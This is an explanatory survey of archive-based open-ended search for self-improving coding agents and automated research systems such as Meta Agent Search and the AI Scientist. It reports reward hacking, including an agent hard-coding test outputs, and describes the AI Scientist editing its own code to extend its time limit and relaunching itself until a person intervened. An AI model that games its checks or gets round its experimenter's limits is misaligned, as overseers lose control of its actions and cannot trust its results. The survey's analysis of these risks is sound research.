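# Archive-based open-ended search in self-improving agents and automated research systems

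## What an archive is and why a search might need one

Archive-based open-ended search is a method for improving programs, AI agents or research ideas by automated trial and error. The system stores many of the variants it has produced, including weak ones, in an archive and can start its next attempt from any of them. The search is open-ended if it is meant to keep producing new and useful variants instead of stopping at one best answer. The method comes from evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. In the 2020s, researchers began to apply it to AI agents that rewrite their own code and to systems that carry out machine-learning research with little human help.

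Keeping weak variants as possible parents costs money because the search will spend some of its attempts on descendants that are just as weak. The argument for keeping them, which is older than any of these systems, is that a search often reaches a very good variant through variants that score worse than the best one already found.

### Agents and the search loop

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) treats an AI agent as a foundation model inside a scaffold. The foundation model is a large pretrained network of the kind behind chatbots. It does the reasoning, but by itself it only turns input into output and retains nothing between calls. The scaffold, which some papers call a "harness", is the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model that let it open files, run programs and work on a task over many steps. The agent at step t is A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t),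 where θ_t is the model's weights and Σ_t is the scaffold. Changing the weights requires training, which is slow and expensive. The scaffold is mostly text and code, so an agent can edit it, or undo the edit, far more quickly. Archive-based systems therefore usually leave the model fixed and search over scaffolds.

A coding agent works on software. It inspects a code repository, changes files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. A research agent is built the same way but does a different job, such as proposing a hypothesis, then writing and running the experiment. Since a scaffold is itself software, a coding agent can modify its own. Some designs use a task agent to solve the tasks and a meta agent to modify agents, while others let one agent do both. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes to an agent from changes to the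 programs it writes. By their criteria, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, improves programs but not itself. The search procedure looks much the same whether a system is changing agents or programs.

In each round of the search, the system chooses a parent from the versions it has and modifies the parent's code, often after reading the logs of tasks the parent failed. It then runs the result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and decides whether to keep the new version. Zhou and colleagues write this last step as a replacement, in which A_{t+1} is the candidate if the system accepts it and A_t if not. This formula keeps only one agent at a time. With an archive, keeping a version and continuing from it become separate decisions, so a system may store an agent in round 5 and first build on it in round 50. Parent selection is the rule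 for choosing which stored version to modify next. A descendant's lineage is the chain of modifications that leads to it from the first agent.

### Proving an improvement and testing for one

The strictest standard anyone has set for a self-modification is mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The proof searcher works through pairs of possible rewrites and proofs. When it finds a proof that switching to a rewrite now yields more utility than leaving the code alone, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including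 the proof searcher.

This procedure accepts the first rewrite that passes, but it is not greedy. If the machine leaves its code alone, the proof searcher keeps running, so the value of waiting includes every better rewrite it might find later. A rewrite passes only if its value exceeds the value of waiting. The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time and memory also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

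For agents built on foundation models, there is a more basic obstacle than Gödel's theorem, because nobody has axioms from which to prove that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The effect of even this apparently useful change depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool tuned for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Instead of proving that a change helps, researchers can run the modified agent on a benchmark and count the tasks it solves.

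A benchmark score measures what a variant can do now, but it is at best indirect evidence of what later edits could make of that variant, which Schmidhuber's proofs had to take into account. Zhang and colleagues give this gap as their reason for keeping an archive. They say a system that relies on test results can get stuck at a local optimum, a version that beats all its near neighbours but is still far from the best possible.

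### Deception and stepping stones

Most trial-and-error search methods assume that changes to good solutions lead to better ones. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that this assumption fails on deceptive problems, where a search has to pass through low-scoring solutions to reach higher-scoring ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate deception with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when one tries to pull one's fingers out. The only way to get free is to push the fingers together, even though that looks like a step backwards.

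A stepping stone is a variant of little value in itself that makes a later, better variant reachable. Stepping stones are hard to recognise in advance because they often do not resemble the goal, as Woolley and Stanley (2012) stress in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*. Stanley and Lehman give the example of the microwave oven in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Its key component was already powering radar sets when Percy Spencer noticed in 1946 that one had melted a chocolate bar. Someone trying to improve ovens in 1935 would have had no reason to look at radar.

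Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed novelty search, which drops the goal from the scoring and rewards variants for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a variant x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in behaviour, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i). The neighbours μ_i come from the current population and from an archive of past variants that were novel when they appeared. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley defined behaviour as the robot's final position. A robot that hits a new wall earns a reward. Once robots have hit all the easy walls, the only way to do something new is to get further into the maze.

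In their 2011 experiments, Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search on a hard maze with dead ends close to the goal. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. The same evolutionary algorithm succeeded in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded closeness to the goal and in 4 when it picked parents at random, so following the score was no better than ignoring it on this maze. But Lehman and Stanley had designed the maze to be deceptive. When they removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off and keep reaching new places indefinitely, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for the goal-directed version. The experiments show that deception can defeat a search that follows its score, but they can't show how deceptive the space of agent scaffolds is.

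### Four rules for what to keep

In novelty search, the archive mainly records where the search has been. For self-improving agents, the choice of which stored versions may become parents matters more, and four rules cover most cases.

The simplest strategy is a linear search, which always modifies the latest version that still works, regardless of its score. It needs almost no storage and no comparison between versions. Zhang and colleagues use it as a baseline, returning to an earlier version only when the newest agent has broken its own ability to edit code. The weakness of linear search is that every version after a bad edit has to build on that edit or repair it.

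Greedy search continues from the best version so far. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system that works this way even though it stores every agent it has made. The highest-scoring agent is always the parent of the next one, and it can consult the stored agents and their results. The score gives half its weight to benchmark performance, a quarter to low cost and a quarter to speed, with a penalty for running out of time. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the share of tasks solved rose from 17 to 53 percent on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that people have checked for solvability.

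That run also shows an advantage of greedy search over linear search. Version 13's score on the SWE-bench problems fell to 27 percent, and a linear search would have had to continue from that version. The greedy search could not use version 13 as a parent because version 12 had done better on three of the four benchmarks and was also cheaper and faster. Version 14 then reached 53 percent.

A system can also keep every working version and give each some chance of becoming a parent, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A low score makes a version less likely to be chosen but does not rule it out.

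MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced, keeps the best design found in each niche. The user picks a performance measure and a few features of interest, and the features define a grid. In a search for fast robots, the features might be height and weight, with one cell for tall heavy robots, one for tall light robots, and so on. The algorithm fills part of the grid with random designs, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a modified copy of its design, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A slow heavy robot therefore never competes with a fast light one. In a test on small neural networks for pattern recognition, MAP-Elites found a better single network than a conventional evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone and used the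 same number of evaluations. Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of four of the resulting networks and found that the lineages passed through many distant cells. These data, which they called preliminary, are consistent with networks in one region serving as stepping stones to another.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, an agent solves 30 percent of its test tasks. Edit A raises the score to 33, and no further edit to that version helps. Edit B gives the original agent a new tool, but the agent uses it clumsily and the score drops to 27. One more edit, to the tool's instructions, would raise that version's score to 45.

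| Rule | If the search tries A first | If the search tries B first |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | Builds on A and never passes 33 | Builds on B and reaches 45 |
| Best version | Builds on A and never passes 33 | Returns to the original, later finds A, never passes 33 |
| Every working version | Keeps the original, A and B; reaches 45 after choosing B as parent | Same |
| Best in each niche | Reaches 45 if B has a niche to itself; otherwise discards B | Same |

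Whether linear search succeeds here depends on luck. Greedy search fails in either order because of a three-point lead, which is one or two tasks on a 50-task test.

Keeping everything leaves the path open but makes the search take longer to follow it, because each useless descendant added to the archive makes B less likely to be picked in the next round. Suppose the archive starts with the original, A and B. Each round, the system picks one parent, with equal probability, and adds another useless descendant unless it picks B. The chance that it has picked B within n rounds is n/(n+2), which is 50 percent after two rounds and 83 percent after ten. Picking parents in proportion to their scores would lower B's chance in the first round from 33 to 30 percent, because B has the lowest score of the three.

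Niches remove the crowding if the grid separates agents by differences that will matter later, which its designer has to guess. If the grid separates agents with the new tool from agents without it, A displaces the original, B has a cell to itself, and A's useless descendants never take up more cells. The chance of picking B within n rounds is then 1 − (1/2)^n, or 75 percent after two rounds and over 99.9 percent after ten. If the grid instead sorts agents by code length, and B lands in the same cell as A or the original, the search discards B.

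The example is biased in favor of using an archive because it was constructed to include a successful path through B. Most agents that score 27 when their parent scored 30 are worse and don't lead to better ones.

### Reward hacking

Deception occurs when a variant worth keeping scores too low. Scores can also be too high because of reward hacking, which means doing well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking". For example, a coding agent asked to repair a function that fails a test might rewrite it to return the exact values the test checks for. The function would then pass the test but still be broken for every other input.

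None of the four steps in the search loop catches this, because the loop compares versions only by their scores. Zhou and colleagues note that a passing test checks only selected behaviour. When the same tasks are used to help produce changes, select among them and measure the final result, they add, adaptation to the evaluator can look like general progress. The usual precaution is a held-out test, a set of tasks that the search never used. It exposes tricks that work only on the familiar tasks, but it can miss those that work equally well on the new ones.

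An archive gives such tricks a way to spread. A variant that cheats has a high score, which makes it a likely parent under most selection rules, and its descendants inherit the cheating code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They also count the archive among their safeguards, because it preserves a lineage that people can inspect. Inspection has to cover the whole lineage, because defects can outlast their source. Zhou and colleagues describe this problem in libraries where agents store reusable skills. A defective skill can shape the skills that an agent derives later, and deleting the original leaves those descendants in place.

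## Automated Design of Agentic Systems: a fixed designer that reads its archive

The four rules in the previous section all pick one stored version and modify it. In Meta Agent Search, an early algorithm for discovering AI agents, a foundation model instead reads the entire archive and then writes a new agent. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) introduced the algorithm in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* as a first example of a research area they call ADAS, and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

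Most earlier attempts to automate agent design changed only the wording of prompts. Hu and colleagues had the designer write agents in Python, so it could in principle produce any agent a programmer could. They supplied a framework of under 100 lines that handles calls to the foundation model. The designer fills in one function, which takes a question and returns an answer. The resulting agents play no part in designing later ones.

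### One round of the search

The archive starts with agents that people designed. In the simplest, chain-of-thought, the model reasons step by step before it answers. Self-consistency collects five such answers and combines them, for example by majority vote. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its answer up to five times, and in LLM Debate, copies of the model argue in different roles for two rounds. Another agent gathers deliberately varied answers and combines them. For some benchmarks, Hu and colleagues added an agent that first identifies the principles behind a question and one that picks an expert role to answer in.

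At the start of each round, the meta agent (GPT-4o in these experiments) receives a description of the benchmark, the framework code, and every archived agent with its score. Its instructions are to maximise the score by proposing "interestingly new agents", and to look for lessons and stepping stones in the archived agents. It returns its reasoning, a name for the new agent, and the code.

The meta agent then reviews its proposal. It compares the design with those in the archive, replaces it if it is not new enough, and corrects any mistakes. Another pass checks the code against a list of common errors. Next, the system runs the agent on validation questions, using the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the agent's model. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets the error message and has up to five attempts to fix the code. The system then adds the agent and its score to the archive, even if the score is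 low. A search lasts 25 or 30 rounds.

### An archive without parents

Meta Agent Search draws each new agent f from a distribution that depends on the whole archive A, f ~ Π(· | A), whereas a branching system first picks a parent p from A and then draws f from Π(· | p). Meta Agent Search therefore needs no rule for selecting parents, and its agents have no lineage, since a new design may borrow from any number of earlier designs or from none.

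Weak designs can still help Meta Agent Search. In the previous section's invented example, a branching search succeeds if it happens to pick the low-scoring version B as a parent. Meta Agent Search would instead show B to the meta agent in every later round, and success would depend on whether the meta agent recognised a good idea in B despite its low score. The meta agent also judges which designs are new, but it compares only designs and code, whereas novelty search measured differences in behaviour.

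The designer's weights and instructions stay the same during the search, and only the archive in its prompt grows, so finding an agent that is better at puzzles does not produce a better designer. Hu and colleagues propose applying the search to the designer itself as future work. Zhang and colleagues later compared a fixed designer with one that rewrites its own code.

### Results from 2024

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search on each of five benchmarks. Each puzzle in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Hu and colleagues used 20 easy puzzles for the search and 60 for the test, all with grids of at most five by five cells. The other benchmarks were DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (school mathematics in several languages), MMLU (questions from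 many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The table gives test scores with GPT-3.5 as percentages of correct answers, except on DROP, where the F1 score gives partial credit.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Best agent from the search |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| DROP | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 34.6 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large. On MMLU and GPQA, the margins of error overlap, at about three points either way. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of these questions, which would limit how much a better scaffold could help. They also tested a method that optimises only prompts. It scored 69.1 on DROP and 30.6 on MGSM, well below the agents written in code.

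Some of the designs worked outside the benchmark that produced them. The best of three agents from the MGSM search scored 69.5 percent on GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, against 43.6 for the best hand-designed agent. On DROP, the MGSM agents reached 71.9, better than any hand-designed agent but below the 79.4 from the search on DROP itself. On GPQA, they did slightly worse than the best hand-designed agent. Agents from the ARC search also kept their lead on stronger models, with a best score of 37.0 percent against 23.0 on GPT-4o and 48.3 against 39.3 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best design for GPT-3.5 was not the best for either of those models, which did better with simpler feedback and more refinement.

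The GPT-3.5 score on ARC is probably too high. Hu and colleagues ran every discovered agent on the 60 test puzzles, five times each, and reported the best result, so the puzzles no longer served as a held-out test. If all 25 agents had a true accuracy of 8 percent, the same as self-consistency, and their errors were independent, the luckiest would still score about 11 percent on average. That 3-point difference is roughly half of the reported gain. But luck with GPT-3.5 would not carry over to another model, and on GPT-4o all three transferred agents beat every hand-designed one.

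### The best agent for the puzzles

The meta agent named its best ARC design the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". For each puzzle, the agent has GPT-3.5 write five programs that might implement the rule. It runs them on the worked examples and discards any that fail every example. GPT-3.5 then comments on each surviving program four times, once in the style of a human reviewer and once each as an expert on efficiency, readability and simplicity. The agent revises each program three times using the comments and test results. Finally, it gives the model the three programs that pass the most examples, and the model writes the answer program.

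Hu and colleagues trace this design through the archive. Round 3 produced an agent that generated several answers, refined them and combined the best. Varied feedback appeared in round 5, expert reviewers in round 11 and human-like feedback in round 12. None of the three feedback ideas scored highly when it first appeared, and Hu and colleagues call them stepping stones that the final agent combined.

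The code casts some doubt on how much the feedback contributes. To remove repetition, it splits all the comments into single words, deletes the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model that revises the program receives a list of words instead of advice. A revised version also replaces the old one as long as it passes at least one example, even if the old one passed more.

A simpler explanation for the higher score is that the agent makes more attempts. With k surviving programs it makes 7k + 6 calls to the model, or 41 if all five survive. Self-consistency makes five or six calls and Self-Refine at most 11. Hu and colleagues did not give the hand-designed agents the same number of calls, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the higher score comes from a better design or from more computation.

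### What reading the archive adds

The sequence of ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 is consistent with the designer learning from its archive, but GPT-4o might have produced a similar agent without reading the earlier ones. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this by changing what the designer saw. In the full-archive setting, it saw the seven seed agents and everything discovered since, as in the original algorithm. In the seeds-only setting, it saw only the seed agents, so its 30 designs were independent attempts. In the seven-best setting, which they call "evolutionary", it saw the seven highest-scoring agents so far.

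El and colleagues ran three searches per setting with the same GPT-4o designer and GPT-3.5 agents. They picked the agent that scored highest on training questions in each search and tested it on separate questions.

| Benchmark | Best seed agent | Full archive | Seeds only | Seven best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
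| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The full archive did worse than the seeds alone on every benchmark. Most of the difference comes from MGSM. On the other three benchmarks the gap is 0.7 to 1.6 points, too small to mean much with three searches per setting. Reading all the earlier designs therefore brought no visible benefit and may have hurt performance in mathematics. El and colleagues also conclude that selecting the best designs improves the search. This is true compared with using the full archive, but the seven-best setting was only slightly ahead of the seeds alone on the training questions and slightly behind on the test questions.

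It is hard to tell from this experiment why the full archive did badly, because the length of the prompt and the quality of its contents changed together. By the last round, the prompt contained 36 agents, many of them weak, while the other two settings always showed seven. The result also provides little evidence about branching, because no setting required the meta agent to modify one chosen design.

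Giving the designer seed agents to read may not always help. When Hu and colleagues started the search with an empty archive, the score on MGSM rose from 53.4 to 67.5, while the scores on the other three question-answering benchmarks fell by between one and six points. They suggest that ready-made patterns had narrowed the search in mathematics. Their margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between searches, so more runs are needed to confirm the difference.

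A later experiment suggests that the form of the record matters. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a designer that keeps a running list of recurring failures, with the fixes it has tried for each and their results. Replacing this list with a raw archive of agents, scores, logs and diagnostic reports lowered the average score on three interactive benchmarks from 88.8 to 52.7, below the 61.3 of a hand-designed agent. In one crafting game, the designer with the raw archive kept returning to its high-scoring agents and rewriting their prompts. It never discovered that the agent was typing "get quartz" where the game required "get 1 quartz". The logs in this experiment were much longer than anything in the archive of Meta Agent Search, which holds only code and scores, so the difference between a list and a raw archive could well be smaller there.

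### New designs with similar behaviour

The meta agent's instructions call for new designs, but a new design may succeed and fail on the same questions as an old one. El and colleagues compared which training questions each agent answered correctly and found that most agents solved much the same ones, especially in the seven-best setting. If the agents had specialised, a system could have sent each question to the agent most likely to solve it.

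Agents from the full-archive setting looked less alike. This may be partly because the similarity measure counts agents as alike when they succeed on the same questions, which makes weak agents look distinctive, although El and colleagues found similar trends with a second measure. They also measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one of the 90 agents from three searches answered correctly. Average coverage was 95.9 percent with seeds only, 94.2 percent with the full archive and 94.4 percent with the seven best. Coverage is not very informative for MMLU and GPQA, since 90 agents picking at random from four options would cover almost every question. On MGSM, where random guesses rarely succeed, it was 95.3 percent with seeds only and 89.1 percent with the full archive. There is no sign here that reading the archive led the designer to explore more widely.

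### When the search pays for itself

A single search and its evaluation cost Hu and colleagues about $500 on ARC and $300 on each of the other benchmarks, mostly for running candidate agents on questions. Whoever uses the resulting agent has to recover this cost through cheaper correct answers. Let C₀ be the cost of the search, c the agent's cost per question and a its accuracy. After n questions, each correct answer has cost (C₀ + nc)/(na). For a seed agent with cost c′ and accuracy a′ the figure is c′/a′, because there is no search to pay for. The designed agent becomes the cheaper choice when

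n > C₀ / (c′a/a′ − c),

provided that the denominator is positive. If an agent is 10 percent more accurate than the seed agent, in relative terms, but costs 20 percent more per question, it never catches up.

El and colleagues found a break-even point in only two cases, DROP and MMLU with seeds only, at about 15,000 questions each. The full-archive setting never broke even. Its design costs rose every round as the prompt got longer, and its agents were on average the most expensive to run. The calculation leaves out any loss from a wrong answer beyond the money spent producing it. Where errors are expensive, a more accurate agent could be worth its cost well before the calculated break-even point, or even when the formula gives none.

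### Tests on newer models

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, repeated the search with newer models and compared the results with self-consistency on five samples. On GPQA, with GPT-5 as both designer and agent, Meta Agent Search reached 85.2 percent for $832, while self-consistency reached 87.4 percent for $46. On a set of very hard mathematics questions, the search led by less than a point. On software repair, it scored 27.2 percent, far behind self-consistency's 57.1, but Jwalapuram and colleagues had cut that search to five rounds to save money.

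The GPQA searches ran for the full 30 rounds, and their scores often peaked early and then fell back or levelled off. Designs that included some form of sampling and voting scored 1.3 points above the average, and more specialised forms of coordination added almost nothing. Hu and colleagues had reported steadier improvement on ARC. Jwalapuram and colleagues suspect this came from choosing the best agent by its test score, and they report that Hu and colleagues confirmed in correspondence having evaluated every candidate on the test set. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) reports that an adapted version of the search concentrated on one kind of edit, and that on one benchmark none of its 20 rounds improved on the starting agent.

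Meta Agent Search can miss better designs. Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a benchmark of questions about share prices and designed an agent for it by hand. Their agent uses the model to extract prices and calculate each investor's profits, and ordinary Python code for the coordination and the final comparison. With GPT-5 it scored 96.5 percent, against 57.0 for self-consistency. Meta Agent Search could have written such a program, since it searches over Python code, but after ten rounds its best agent scored 20.2 percent.

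## The AI Scientist and its successors: archives of research ideas and experiments

An archive can also hold research ideas, which take little effort to write down and much more to test. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) described a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments, writes a paper about each idea and reviews the paper, for about $10 to $15 per paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the system with university researchers and has since released two successors. All three systems keep records of earlier attempts, but they differ in how much the next attempt can build on those records.

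### From an idea to a reviewed paper

The first version of The AI Scientist needs a template, a small human-written program that trains a model and plots the results. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates. One covered diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and another covered small language models. The third covered grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on unseen examples long after it has learned its training examples.

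A person starts the archive with one or two example ideas. To add another, the foundation model reads the template's code and the existing ideas, proposes a new one, and explains how it differs. Each idea has a title, an outline of the experiment, and the model's own ratings from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The model can revise the idea over three rounds.

The same model then checks the ideas against the literature through Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. It has up to ten rounds for each idea, and each query returns up to ten papers with their abstracts. The model labels an idea novel if it finds no paper that overlaps significantly, and the system drops the rest.

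For each remaining idea, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments, reading the results of each before preparing the next. If an experiment crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times. After the experiments, Aider writes the paper section by section from its notes and plots.

In the last step, GPT-4o writes five reviews based on the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and merges them into one score and a decision. Lu and colleagues tested this automated reviewer on 500 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022. The average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers was 65 percent, compared with 66 percent for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. But it accepted 31 percent of the papers it should have rejected, compared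 with 17 percent for the human reviewers.

In the full design, the review scores go back into the archive, so the model can use the scores of its earlier ideas when it proposes the next one.

### An archive of untested ideas

The reported runs left out this feedback. To run more work in parallel, Lu and colleagues had the model generate about 50 ideas at the start, without waiting for reviews, so the archive it read contained only untested ideas and its own ratings of them. Lu and colleagues say the change did not lower the average review score, which suggests that the feedback was not helping much, but they give no figures for the comparison.

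Code did not accumulate between projects either, because each project started from the same template. Within a project, the search was linear. A weak idea could act as a stepping stone only if reading it led the model to think of a better one.

Lu and colleagues ran the system with four foundation models on all three templates. This table adds up their results for each model.

| Model | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments completed | Papers completed |
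|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 |

The literature check passed 84 percent of the ideas, and nearly four in ten of those then failed at the experiments. GPT-4o failed to complete a further 24 papers, largely because its LaTeX did not compile. The average review score for each combination of model and template was between 2.0 and about 4. The best paper scored 6, roughly the average for papers that NeurIPS accepts.

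Lu and colleagues examined in detail one of the better papers, which proposed splitting a diffusion model into two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for fine detail. The language model had rated the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty, but the automated reviewer scored the paper 5 and rejected it. The main results matched the experimental logs, and the method improved the generated samples. However, the paper described one worse result as a "3.3% improvement", and the detail branch did not work as described because of a coding error. Lu and colleagues suspect that the method helped for a different reason than the paper gave. Any later ideas built on this paper would start from a real improvement with a doubtful explanation.

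### An independent evaluation

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first version on the energy use of recommender systems. They wrote a template around a simple algorithm for predicting film ratings and supplied two seed ideas, and GPT-4o generated ten more. The literature check had rejected some ideas in their earlier trials, but this time it labelled all 12 novel, including several established techniques such as micro-batching and adaptive learning rates. Beel and colleagues think the check relies on matching keywords instead of comparing the ideas themselves.

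Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors that Aider could not fix. Similarly, in the original results, GPT-4o failed to complete experiments for 67 of the 136 ideas it had judged novel. Some of the experiments that ran were invalid. In one, the system was supposed to compare four settings of a method for testing models, but a coding mistake kept the setting fixed. The system also failed to re-run the baseline, which made the new method look better than it could be.

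Four of the seven finished manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven, but it missed the most serious flaws and objected to weaknesses such as the use of a single small dataset. Beel and colleagues also gave the reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which had been accepted at a conference. It rejected nine, including four of the accepted papers. The reviewer was therefore too harsh in this test, after being too lenient in the developers' test, although ten papers are too few to establish a bias.

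The evaluation covered one research topic, one dataset and one template, and an undergraduate did the practical work. Even so, its conclusions are close to the developers' own advice to treat the generated papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their scientific content at face value.

### Whether the ideas are diverse

The literature check compares an idea with published papers and not with the rest of the archive, so two nearly identical ideas can both pass. The ratings do not measure diversity either, because each applies to a single idea. Lu and colleagues also note that models tend to rate their own ideas too highly. Beel and colleagues found that only the novelty label, not the ratings, affected what the system did next. Only the instruction to explain how a new idea differs from earlier ones pushes the archive towards variety, and the model that wrote the idea also judges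 how it differs.

Lu and colleagues report no measure of diversity among their archived ideas comparable to those used in novelty search and MAP-Elites. They report that the system often produced very similar ideas in separate runs and even with different foundation models. Two of the four diffusion papers they highlight also use a similar idea, a network with two specialised parts. Similarity between runs does not show that the 50 ideas within a run are alike, because the model has access only to the ideas from its own run and has instructions not to repeat them. Counting near-duplicates within each run would be a simple way to check.

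### Attempts to extend the time limit

In the final experiments, each run of the code had a two-hour limit. When a run exceeded it, the pipeline reported the time-out to Aider, which was supposed to change the code and try again. Lu and colleagues report that the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. They do not say how often this happened or whether any of the edits took effect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the episode in a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. Two of its authors had worked on the AI Scientist, so its account is not independent confirmation.

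The model had received a time-out error and had permission to edit the code, and programmers often deal with such errors by raising the limit, so the episode can be explained without supposing that the model wanted to run for longer. The safety problem is that a limit offers little protection if the program it applies to can rewrite it. Lu and colleagues similarly say that bypassing an experimenter's constraints has potential implications for AI safety.

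Lu and colleagues also report that in one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person had to step in. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. It sometimes imported unfamiliar libraries. The freedom to edit code was also useful, because Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create an output folder for one template, and the system fixed the mistake in every run that produced a paper.

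The implementation had very little sandboxing, meaning isolation from the rest of the computer. Lu and colleagues recommended that anyone running the system sandbox it strictly, for example by running it inside a container, blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and limiting storage.

These precautions limit the damage that experimental code can do, but they do not make its results valid. On the language-model template, a few ideas let the model being trained use information about the text it was supposed to predict, which improved its score without making it a better language model. A sandbox would not detect this, since the code stays within its permissions.

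### A tree of experiments

In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a template. They also found the linear sequence of experiments short-sighted and replaced it with a tree.

The second version still shows the model its earlier proposals and asks for something different. The model now writes a general research proposal before there is any code, and it searches the literature while developing the idea instead of only afterwards. The second version also drops the ratings for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Yamada and colleagues cite the evaluation by Beel and colleagues without disputing it, and searching the literature earlier addresses one of its criticisms. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), which compares the novelty checks in such systems, notes that the first version filters its ideas automatically before the experiments, whereas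 in the second a person picks an idea from the generated list.

The system then runs experiments in four stages. It builds a minimal working prototype, tunes settings such as the learning rate, runs the main experiments, and then runs ablations, which remove or change parts of the method to see which ones matter. Each stage has its own tree, with up to 21 nodes in the first stage and up to 12 in each of the others.

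A node is one attempt at an experiment. It stores the plan, the code, any error message, the running time, the measured results, and the plots with the script that drew them. It also stores one model's comments on the run and comments on the plots from a second model that can read images. The system marks the node as buggy if the code crashes or the second model finds a problem with the plots, such as a missing legend.

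To extend the tree, the system picks several nodes at once. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a foundation model picks the most promising working node based on its results, training progress and plot quality. The system then writes a modified version of the chosen experiment, runs it and adds it as a child of the original.

Within a stage, the tree is an archive with lineages, because the system can return to any branch. In practice, the system selects parents almost greedily, except that it can build on broken nodes, expands several nodes in parallel, and uses a model that can select a lower-scoring node. A working node that looks mediocre has no guaranteed chance of being selected, whereas a weak agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

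Between stages, a model selects the best node as the root of the next tree, and the search does not go back to the other branches. Suppose one prototype works fairly well with its initial settings and another does badly until someone lowers its learning rate. The system would probably discard the second prototype at the end of the first stage, just before the stage that could have shown its value.

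Yamada and colleagues did not test the same ideas with a linear search, so their results can't show how much the tree search contributed. Studies that directly compare search rules for machine-learning agents provide better evidence on this.

### The workshop submissions

Yamada and colleagues tested the second version by submitting three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones.

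One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in roughly the top 45 percent of submissions and above the acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the successful paper after the reviews, as they had arranged with the organisers beforehand.

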